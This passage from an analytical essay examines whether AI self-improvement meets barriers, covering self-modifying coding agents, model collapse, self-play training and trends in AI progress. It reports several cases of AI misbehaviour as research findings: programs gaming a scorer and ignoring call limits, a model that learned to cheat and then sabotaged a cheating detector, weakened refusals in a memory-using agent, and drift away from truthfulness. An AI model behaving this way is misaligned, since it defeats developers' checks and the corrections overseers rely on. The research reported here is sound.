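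These results suggest a threshold like von Neumann's for machines that build machines. But the evidence comes from three models and a few rounds on one main task. The threshold may also depend on the number of attempts. If a run with GPT-3.5 has a 12% chance of success, 20 independent runs have a 92% chance of at least one success. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot return to an earlier version after a bad change.

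### Keeping inferior versions

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps its earlier versions in an archive. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive, and a second language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

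The chance that an agent becomes the next parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be chosen.

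Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tests. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot asks it to write short programs in several languages. They also ran three altered versions of the system:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
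| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a poor test of whether gaps between good designs block improvement. It moved to each new agent that still worked, however badly, so after a harmful change the next change started from a worse agent. A search stuck on a local optimum would reject harmful changes. The run that always modified the best agent is a closer comparison. It doubled the SWE-bench score without building on an inferior version, so the first 20 points of improvement did not require passing through a worse design, though the last ten may have.

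The best agent's ancestry fits this. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. As in a population of organisms, the whole system didn't have to get worse first, because the better versions were still in the archive.

However, the scores are noisy. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will usually score between 37% and 63% on a sample of 60, so a small dip may not be a real decline. On Polyglot, the full system solved four more tasks out of 50 than the run that always modified the best agent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's Polyglot run three times and it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems stable, but the other run might have been unlucky. The archive probably helps, but we can't tell from these numbers how wide a valley it can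 cross.

The system certainly can't cross every kind of barrier. It discards any agent that can no longer edit code, so a lineage can pass through designs that work less well but not through designs that don't work at all, like those in Lem's zones of silence. A single change would have to take the lineage past all of those. A parent can attempt such a change safely because it stays intact while it writes its child, much as Golem kept one part of itself working while the other changed.

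About 51% of the new agents could still edit code. A model can propose a great many changes to a scaffold, so if half of them leave it working, each design has far more than the one working neighbour required for Gavrilets's ridges. This high share depends on the model's skill with code, since random edits would break nearly every program.

When the starting agent made every change, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code. The improved agents were therefore better at changing themselves without breaking anything. Yudkowsky expected each change to a brain to make the next more dangerous, but over these 80 iterations the agents' growing skill seems to have outweighed any such effect.

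Most of the gain on SWE-bench did not require recursion. In a run without self-improvement, where the starting agent made all the changes, the score rose 19 points before progress tapered off, compared with 30 points in the full run. The full run also cost about $22,000, while the other cost $10,000, so part of the 11-point difference may be due to the extra spending.

### Scores and descendants

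The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well, on the assumption that better coding agents will have better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, including Schmidhuber, questions this assumption and reports a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for self-improvement. An agent that seems less capable now may have better descendants than one that scores well (The Decoder, *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*).

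Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 60% of its tasks, but its descendants solve 24 out of 60. Agent B solves 50%, and its descendants solve 39 out of 60. A search guided by present scores would modify A again, but one guided by descendants' scores would modify B.

The new system beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing time. The researchers developed one agent with a small model, GPT-5-mini. When they ran it with the larger GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related set of tests.

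They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every agent's clade could act as a Gödel machine would. This makes sense because a Gödel machine's proof must account for everything that would follow from a rewrite. But nobody knows these true values, so the system has to estimate them by producing descendants and testing them.

The mismatch resembles Golem's warning about exits that turn out to be dead ends. The coding agents have a great advantage over Golem, because the system can abandon a poor lineage and go back to an ancestor. Luck may also explain part of the mismatch. The highest scores in a noisy test are usually due partly to luck, which descendants don't inherit, so the agents that appear best would tend to have disappointing descendants even if there were no dead ends.

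Judging agents by their descendants might also make a wide gap harder to cross. If an agent's first few generations of descendants work badly, its clade gets a low estimate, and the system moves its effort elsewhere before any descendant reaches the far side. The estimate is reliable only if early descendants resemble later ones, which is least likely at the edge of a gap.

### Successors and the limit set by the model

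Later systems let agents change more of themselves or learn from more than one lineage. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Its design also relied on agents that code well being good at improving themselves, and skill at other kinds of work is less closely linked to self-improvement. In *Hyperagents* (2026), one editable program contains both the part that does the task and the part that writes later modifications, so the system can change how it improves itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that such systems have made gains in several fields.

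*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem rather than in a separate round of development. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of work on coding agents with a method it calls comparative evolution.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method that chooses two parent agents at a time and pools their code changes, records and test results, so each can learn from what the other tried. This resembles genetic recombination, which makes fitness valleys harder to cross if it happens too often. The problem may be smaller here because an agent that reads both records can choose what to combine.

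Even the most flexible scaffold relies on a fixed language model, so its progress could level off because of the model's limits. A simple test is to give the same scaffold a stronger model. If the score rises at once, the original model was probably limiting its progress.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their best agents with other models. The agent that scored 50.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 33.0% with o3-mini. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, self-modification had raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. But the starting agent scored 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the improved scaffold added only about one point. Switching models raised the Polyglot score further than 80 iterations of self-modification did, which suggests that much of the improved scaffold made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

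Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their agent would have kept improving in a longer run. They suggest that an agent might one day rewrite the program that trains its model. Until agents do so, we can learn little about gaps between kinds of mind from a halt in their progress, because the model that produces most of their reasoning never changes.

### When growing capacity undermines learning

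Growth can also remove the guarantee that an agent can learn from examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) first stated the theorem behind this in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and later revised it in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

The guarantee is the standard one in learning theory. Given enough examples, a learner choosing from a family of rules will very probably choose one that is nearly as good as the best in the family, and the number of examples needed doesn't depend on where the data come from. The family's capacity is its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" and the rest "no" have a capacity of 1. They can label one number either way, but they can't label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". Rules that label a number "yes" wherever a polynomial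 of degree d is positive have a capacity of d + 1.

The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, and that the test data are separate from the training data. It concerns the number of examples, not computing time, and each version covers changes to one aspect of the agent at a time. The agent makes a change only if it can prove that its score will rise immediately. Under these assumptions, the guarantee still holds if and only if the family of all rules the agent could reach has a capacity below some fixed bound K.

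If the family's capacity has no bound, no number of examples is enough to guarantee a low error. For any number m, the family can then label some set of 2m cases in every possible way. Suppose the data come equally often from each of these cases, and a coin flip fixes each case's label in advance. Some rule in the family labels every case correctly, but a learner given m examples sees at most half of the cases, and their labels give no information about the rest. It gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 25%.

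If the family's capacity is at most K, a learner given m examples has an error at most about √(K/m) above the best possible, ignoring constants and a term for the chance of unrepresentative examples. This gap shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, and a family with twice the capacity needs about twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

The revised theorem limits the capacity of all reachable designs taken together. The first version of the paper limited the capacity of each design separately, which is not enough. Suppose each design contains a single fixed list of answers. Each has a capacity of zero because it can label the cases in only one way. But an agent that can pick any of these designs after seeing the data can match whatever labels it finds, and will learn nothing about new cases.

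Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn through changes that each raise its score. They assume that the agent can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening its fit to its data, and that its score includes a bonus for capacity. The bonus is a strong assumption, since few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. An agent without the bonus might grow in the same way, but they don't prove that it would.

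Their remedy is a rule called Two-Gate, which has two conditions. The agent accepts a change only if the new design stays within a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and its error on separate test data is lower than the old design's by more than 2ε + τ. A measured error is unlikely to differ from the true error by more than ε. The old and new measurements may both be off by that much, so the threshold includes 2ε. Each accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ.

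This protection restricts how many changes an agent can accept. If the agent's error is 30%, the lowest error possible within the limit is 10%, and τ is 2 points, it can accept at most ten. In the simulations, agents that followed the rule made a few early changes and then stopped, while agents that kept adding capacity did worse and worse on new data. The rule gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it freely. Someone has to keep it fixed, like a proof checker that an agent relies on but may not edit, or every change to it must preserve the limit.

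*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to how people correct agents. Training and feedback work only on an agent that can still learn from them. An agent might therefore behave well today while changing itself in ways that would leave later corrections with little effect.

### Real agents and outside tests

A real computer can easily meet the theorem's condition. A program of 100 kilobytes contains 800,000 bits, so there are at most 2^800,000 such programs. A family needs at least 2^d rules to label d cases in every possible way, so this family's capacity is at most 800,000. That bound is finite but useless for an agent that takes 200 tests, because with capacity K = 800,000 and m = 200 tests, the formula √(K/m) allows an excess error of about 63, though an error can't be greater than 1. In practice, how fast capacity grows compared with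 the evidence matters more than whether it is finite.

An agent that loses the guarantee can still learn. The theorem concerns the worst possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well from real data even though their capacity is far too great for any useful guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an agent that keeps enlarging its options can't rely on continuing to learn well. Their proofs also don't cover agents whose actions affect the data they later learn from, as most real agents' actions do.

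They expect a coding agent that breaks the rule to seem to have fitted its changes to one set of tests. It might add planning steps, stored examples or repair loops that each help on those tests without making it better at programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence on this. Its Polyglot score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but by only 16.5 on the full set, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. Yet the agent developed on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, so most of the improvement seems to have been real.

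Two-Gate might have prevented it. With 200 tests (m) and a capacity (K) of only 1, √(K/m) is about 0.07, so each change would have to raise the score by more than 14 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points in total on SWE-bench, enough for only two such changes. A rule this strict would protect the agent from false improvements but also reject most true ones.

People also chose the tests for all these agents and knew how to check the answers. A mind beyond the human level might not have such tests. Most SWE-bench problems, for example, come from faults that programmers have already fixed. An agent could find out whether a change to itself had worked without understanding the change, so the experiments mostly avoid the difficulty of recognising a better mind.

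Even simple tests can mislead a self-improving system. In one early version of STOP, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also set limits on how often a program could call the model, but new versions often left out the instructions about these limits for simplicity. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the system selected those programs. The scores rose, but the programs no longer did what the researchers wanted.

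## Language models trained repeatedly on their own output

An agent that edits only the program around a fixed language model leaves the model's knowledge and skill intact. If the agent also retrains the model on text the model wrote, mistakes in one version become training data for the next. Researchers call one result of this feedback "model collapse."

### A bell curve copied from copies

In the simplest example, which needs no neural network, someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to the results. They then draw 100 new numbers from that curve, fit a new curve to those numbers, and repeat. Two numbers describe each curve: its mean and its variance, which measures how widely it spreads.

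The usual (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) notes that with n samples, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its original value, and after 500 it is under 1%.

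Correcting the bias doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a version that divides by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. The variance still shrinks to zero in the long run because random errors compound. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling, but a typical run has only about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds.

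When a language model is trained repeatedly on its own output, rare things disappear first. Suppose someone copies a text by drawing the same number of words at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, and then copies the copy in the same way. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next copy, and after that it can never return. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds of copying a word survives is roughly proportional to how often it first occurred. A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Real language models are trained on such large data sets that chance alone would cause collapse very slowly.

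### Collapse in language models

Collapse can be much faster in practice. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set. The researchers trained the next version on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

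In five runs that kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

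The text generation method probably sped up the collapse. It searched for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual text was less likely to end up in the next model's training data.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measures how the training procedure affects a model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. In theory, training a model on exact random samples of its own output leaves its entropy unchanged on average. But the standard procedure excludes the least likely words and goes through the generated answers twice. Under that procedure, each round kept about 80% of the entropy, which would leave about a third after five rounds. Restoring the unlikely words raised the share kept to 86%, and going through the answers only once raised it to 94%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat.

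### Keeping old data and adding new

In most demonstrations of collapse, researchers discard the old data at every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each generation started from fresh random weights, so a loss of plasticity cannot explain the results. Error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the original data need not come from people, as long as they stay fixed while the models change.

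A simple linear model shows why keeping data from earlier rounds helps. Suppose the first round of fitting causes one unit of squared error. If each round replaces the data, every round adds another unit, so the error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If the data accumulate, the ith round supplies 1/i of the total, so it adds 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. But in a model that generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

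Several theorems give conditions under which repeated retraining is safe:

- *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that it is stable if the first model is good enough and each round reuses a large enough share of real data. No new data are necessary.
- Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that if the data accumulate, later models can stay close to the truth even as the real share shrinks towards zero. Their proof requires models that respond smoothly to small changes. Without that assumption, they construct cases in which the first model is excellent and the second may already be bad, though the original data are still there.
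- Turgeman and Tirer study bell curves fitted to a growing mixture of real and generated data. For each new batch, multiply its real share by the fraction of all the data that it makes up. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum of these products grows without bound.

If the batches in the third case are equal in size, batch t makes up about 1/t of the data accumulated so far. It is enough for 1% of every batch to be real data, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If the real share of each batch also falls as 1/t, there is too little real data, because the products of the two shares fall as 1/t² and their sum is finite.

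Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real data, halving the average squared error of the mean takes about twice as many rounds, the same as with real data alone. If a quarter is real, it takes about four times as many, and if 1% is real, about a million billion times as many.

### Imitation and selection

A model trained on its own output can be stable without improving. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that pure self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve. Training penalises any difference between the new model's output and the old model's, so an exact copy, with zero penalty, is the best possible successor. The paper's general conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that self-improvement is not near unless language models also gain a way to build symbolic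 models.

The argument is sound for pure imitation, but its general conclusion doesn't follow, because a training loop can select among a model's outputs before training on them. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a checker can pick out the successes from many attempts, and the next version can train on those alone. The paper allows for this, since it says the outcome depends on whether something outside the model can still correct it.

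A mind can improve by working out the consequences of what it already has, even if a checker inside a computer supplies no new facts about the world. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with only the rules to determine who had won. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### Models that judge and question themselves

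Most questions have no rules that settle the answer, so some researchers have the model judge its own answers. In 2024, a group at Meta and New York University had a 70-billion-parameter model score its answers and train on the results. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the first version's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 10% of the time, rising to 15% for the second version and 20% for the third. But the answers also more than doubled in length, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers.

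Other models write their own questions. In a method called R-Zero, a questioner and a solver start as copies of one model. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the answers match that one, because this suggests that the question is moderately difficult.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. One cause was that R-Zero judges a question's difficulty by how much the solver's answers vary. A missing condition also makes the answers vary, so the method treated broken questions as hard ones. By round five, only 40% of all questions were valid, and only 28% of those that passed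 the filter for moderate difficulty were valid.

To test whether invalid questions did harm, the researchers trained the solver on a set of 1,273 questions and, separately, on the same set with its 507 invalid questions repaired. The solver scored 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one. The questioner also kept generating the same few problems in different words.

Their own method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. During the loop, R-Quest also compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is the same problem in a different form. If each comparison has a 10% chance of finding a match, the question has a 43% chance of passing (0.9⁸). If each has a 30% chance, the question's chance of passing falls to 6%.

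| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | At least 94.5% |
| Share of the five commonest problem types in round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions in round 10 | 2% | 55% |
| Average mathematics score in round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

R-Quest remained stable, but its gains did not build on one another. More than half of the total gain came in the first round, and the last five rounds added only about 0.3 points to its best score. It also had help from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the questions used to teach the solver to recognise invalid ones.

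Results from other loops vary. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model that works with images and text was still improving in its fifth and last round. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports strong early gains for models that search for information, but results after the second round depended on the model's size. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". The R-Quest and R-Zero results fit that claim, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the MM-Zero model would have levelled off.

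### What an outside check adds

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) distinguishes self-training loops by what they rely on outside the model. R-Zero relies on nothing outside it. Absolute Zero runs Python code to verify answers, SPICE draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents, and the paper's own method, R-Few, uses some examples written by people. An outside check helps because its errors do not grow with the model's. In R-Zero, the solver's mistakes become part of the answer key, so the key gets worse as the solver does.

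The longest of these loops relies on the program Lean to check each proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with about 3,300 mathematical statements and a model with 7 billion parameters. For every statement the model had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the original statements than a version with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. The smaller model had the advantage of practising on those statements throughout.

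Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a theorem is worth proving. The copy that wrote the practice theorems was rewarded for ones that were hard but possible for the solver, and it learned to produce long, convoluted statements. Late in training, over 80% of its statements were chains of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, the Guide, which scored each theorem for relevance and clarity. People shaped its standards by reading the practice theorems and rewriting its instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

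The Guide kept the theorems simple but seemed to improve the results only slightly. Extrapolating from each run, the researchers estimated that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Removing some training data from the fit changed such estimates by about 1 point. Both runs did clearly better than training without practice theorems.

The solver's answers can also become too similar. With one common training method, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a given theorem, so it always succeeded or always failed. No theorem then counted as moderately hard, so the copy that wrote the theorems had nothing to learn from. A different training method avoided this.

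Even a perfect check covers only the cases that come up in training. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself and was far stronger than any human. The opponent won most of its games with an odd strategy that human amateurs could copy. KataGo's training games had been scored correctly, but that strategy had rarely come up in them.

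### When aims drift

Checks work best for skills such as programming and mathematics, so a loop may improve these while other qualities decline. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself* describes a 2026 framework called SAHOO, whose developers found that a model could get better at writing code while becoming less truthful. Most of the useful gains came in the first few rounds. After about five to eight rounds, further gains came with larger losses in alignment, meaning how well the model keeps to what its developers want. SAHOO measures how far each version has moved from its intended behaviour and stops the loop at a set limit. The post is a second-hand account and doesn't report how large the losses were.

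An agent's aims can drift even if its weights stay fixed. In 2025, Shuai Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that learned from a memory of its past work. It refused about 99% of harmful requests before it built up this memory and about 54% afterwards.

Training a model against a check it can cheat may also change its aims. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing how to fool the tests for certain programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage a tool for detecting such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there mostly prevented cheating from leading to other misbehavior. The damage therefore depended partly on how the model interpreted its cheating, which test scores don't measure.

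The model kept or improved its ability in all three cases, so this kind of drift would be a barrier to growth only for a mind that cares about keeping its aims.

### Missing information or a gap between designs

Most of these failures happen because the training loop lacks information. A model of the same size and design works well if it trains on the original text or on repaired questions. The collapsed models also show no sign of being partway to a better design, since more rounds of the same training made them worse and nobody has seen one eventually improve. Developers can return to the version from round three if they saved it.

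A mind that had discarded both its earlier versions and its original data would be worse off, because retraining on its own output could not restore a fact missing from every copy. It would be as stuck as Golem XIII, but because of the information it had discarded rather than its position among possible designs.

The closest thing to a gap is between problems a model sometimes solves and problems it never solves, because the latter give it no successes to learn from, however reliable the checker. In the Lean experiment, the model never solved 1,346 of the statements in 4 million attempts with ordinary training. With easier theorems as stepping stones, it solved almost 10% of them in 8 million attempts. It had twice as many attempts, but it made steady progress on these statements from the start, so the stepping stones probably helped.

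Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. They prove that if the network is well connected, a system that moves through it at random, proving theorems, can increase its stock of proved theorems exponentially. If the theorems instead formed clusters with few links between them, the system might exhaust one cluster long before it reached the next. That would be a barrier much like Lem's, but someone outside could get the system across by supplying a single linking theorem.

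## Successive AI models built with the help of AI

The models in those experiments retrained on their own output, for at most a few hundred rounds. AI laboratories run a much larger loop, in which people use each model to write code, generate training data and run experiments that help build the next. No other loop of this kind runs on a comparable scale. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its own work changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and since 2025 AI agents have written and edited entire files.

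### How one model follows another

A laboratory can train its next model from random weights or continue training an earlier one. If it starts from random weights, the old model contributes code, data and ideas but no weights. This is rebuilding, so a gap between the two models can't stop the laboratory. Premise 4 of the barrier argument, that there is no way round the gap, then fails.

The laboratory still has to know what to build. Engineers usually test ideas on small models before they pay for a large one, so they could miss a design that works only at full size. Finding or recognising a better design could therefore be a barrier, even if nothing prevents building it.

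A continued model starts from the old weights and changes in small steps, so a gap or a loss of plasticity could stop it. But the laboratory keeps a copy of the old weights and can go back to them or start from scratch. Premise 4 is more plausible for a model that has to improve itself by retraining its own weights and can't start from scratch.

### The record since 2023

If laboratories met a barrier, the best models would stop improving despite more effort, then improve suddenly when somebody changed the method. Under diminishing returns, progress would not need to stop or jump. If the laboratories had reached a ceiling, no change of method would help.

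Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the models that set records, from data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
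| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

At first sight, the record seems to have met a barrier and then crossed it. It rose by only 0.3 points in the 352 days after GPT-4's release, although developers' effort was growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories two- to threefold. OpenAI then released o1-mini, which beat the record by 6.6 points. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through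 a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the record among models without this training. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the longest gap between records was 104 days.

But the record began to climb before the method changed. It rose by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, a rate of about 11 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, though it says the two roughly coincide.

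The old method also got past the supposed barrier. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, about the same as o1-mini, which had come out only 24 weeks earlier. Reasoning models were well ahead by then, so the new method was faster, but laboratories didn't need it to reach that level.

The newest scores show no sign of another halt. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the current record at 174, within the range of 165 to 175 that Epoch's trend line, drawn from data up to June, gives for early December 2026. The comparison is rough because the scale may have changed: Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led a separate index by the research company Artificial Analysis in November with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62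 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored about 57.

### Simpler explanations of the pause and the jump

The pause after GPT-4 may largely reflect when companies released their models. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above a straight line through the records set by non-reasoning models, and Claude 3 Opus scored about 3 points below it. If one company releases a model well ahead of a steady trend and the next record-setter is a little behind the trend, the record seems to stand still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record run.

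Other laboratories were catching up during that year. Meta's best openly available model went from 109.7 in February 2023 to 122.6 in April 2024. Followers would also catch up if there were a barrier at GPT-4's level, but several companies then passed that level with models of the same general kind.

The index is also too imprecise to show that progress stopped. GPT-4's interval is more than 9 points wide, and its June 2023 version scores 4.3 points lower than its March version. A real improvement or decline of several points could have gone undetected during the pause.

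Epoch's scoring method may slightly favour reasoning models. Aigazine reports that in 2026 Epoch began to count each model's best result across all its settings. Many reasoning models have several settings for how long they think, which gives them more chances of a lucky score. If a model has three equally good settings and each score has a random error of about 1 point, the best of the three will be about 0.8 points too high on average. That bias is too small to explain a jump of 6.6 points.

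Most of the jump is probably real, because it also appears when the underlying model stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, mainly by rewarding correct answers. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 133.1 for V3. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one trained to reason scores 5.7 points higher.

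However, this training did not have to pass through a range of designs that fail. DeepSeek reported that the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. Its answers were sometimes hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek corrected in R1. But the model kept working throughout, and small changes to its weights made it better at mathematics. Reasoning training seems to have given laboratories a new way to improve models.

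### When AI supplies the research effort

Diminishing returns explain the record at least as well as a barrier does. If each year's gain takes several times as much computing as the last and two or three times as many people, steady progress depends on resources that can't multiply forever. Progress would slow when the money ran out, even if there were no barrier.

Once AI does the research, though, each improvement also adds to the research effort. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. In the simplest model, this depends only on r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once.

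Suppose that AI does all the research and that a system twice as capable does twice as much of it per year. For capability to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

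If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

With r at 2, the model gives infinitely many doublings in 3.4 years, so its assumptions must break down before then. With r at 0.5, capability keeps growing, but after a few doublings it grows so slowly that an observer might think it had stopped. At a barrier, r would fall to almost zero and stay there until somebody found a way across, however capable the researchers were.

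### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth will slow long before AI is far above the human level. He mainly argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion, because it requires very fast growth over several orders of magnitude, and fast growth usually levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

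Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries are gone no matter who is looking.
- **One bottleneck is enough to slow everything.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
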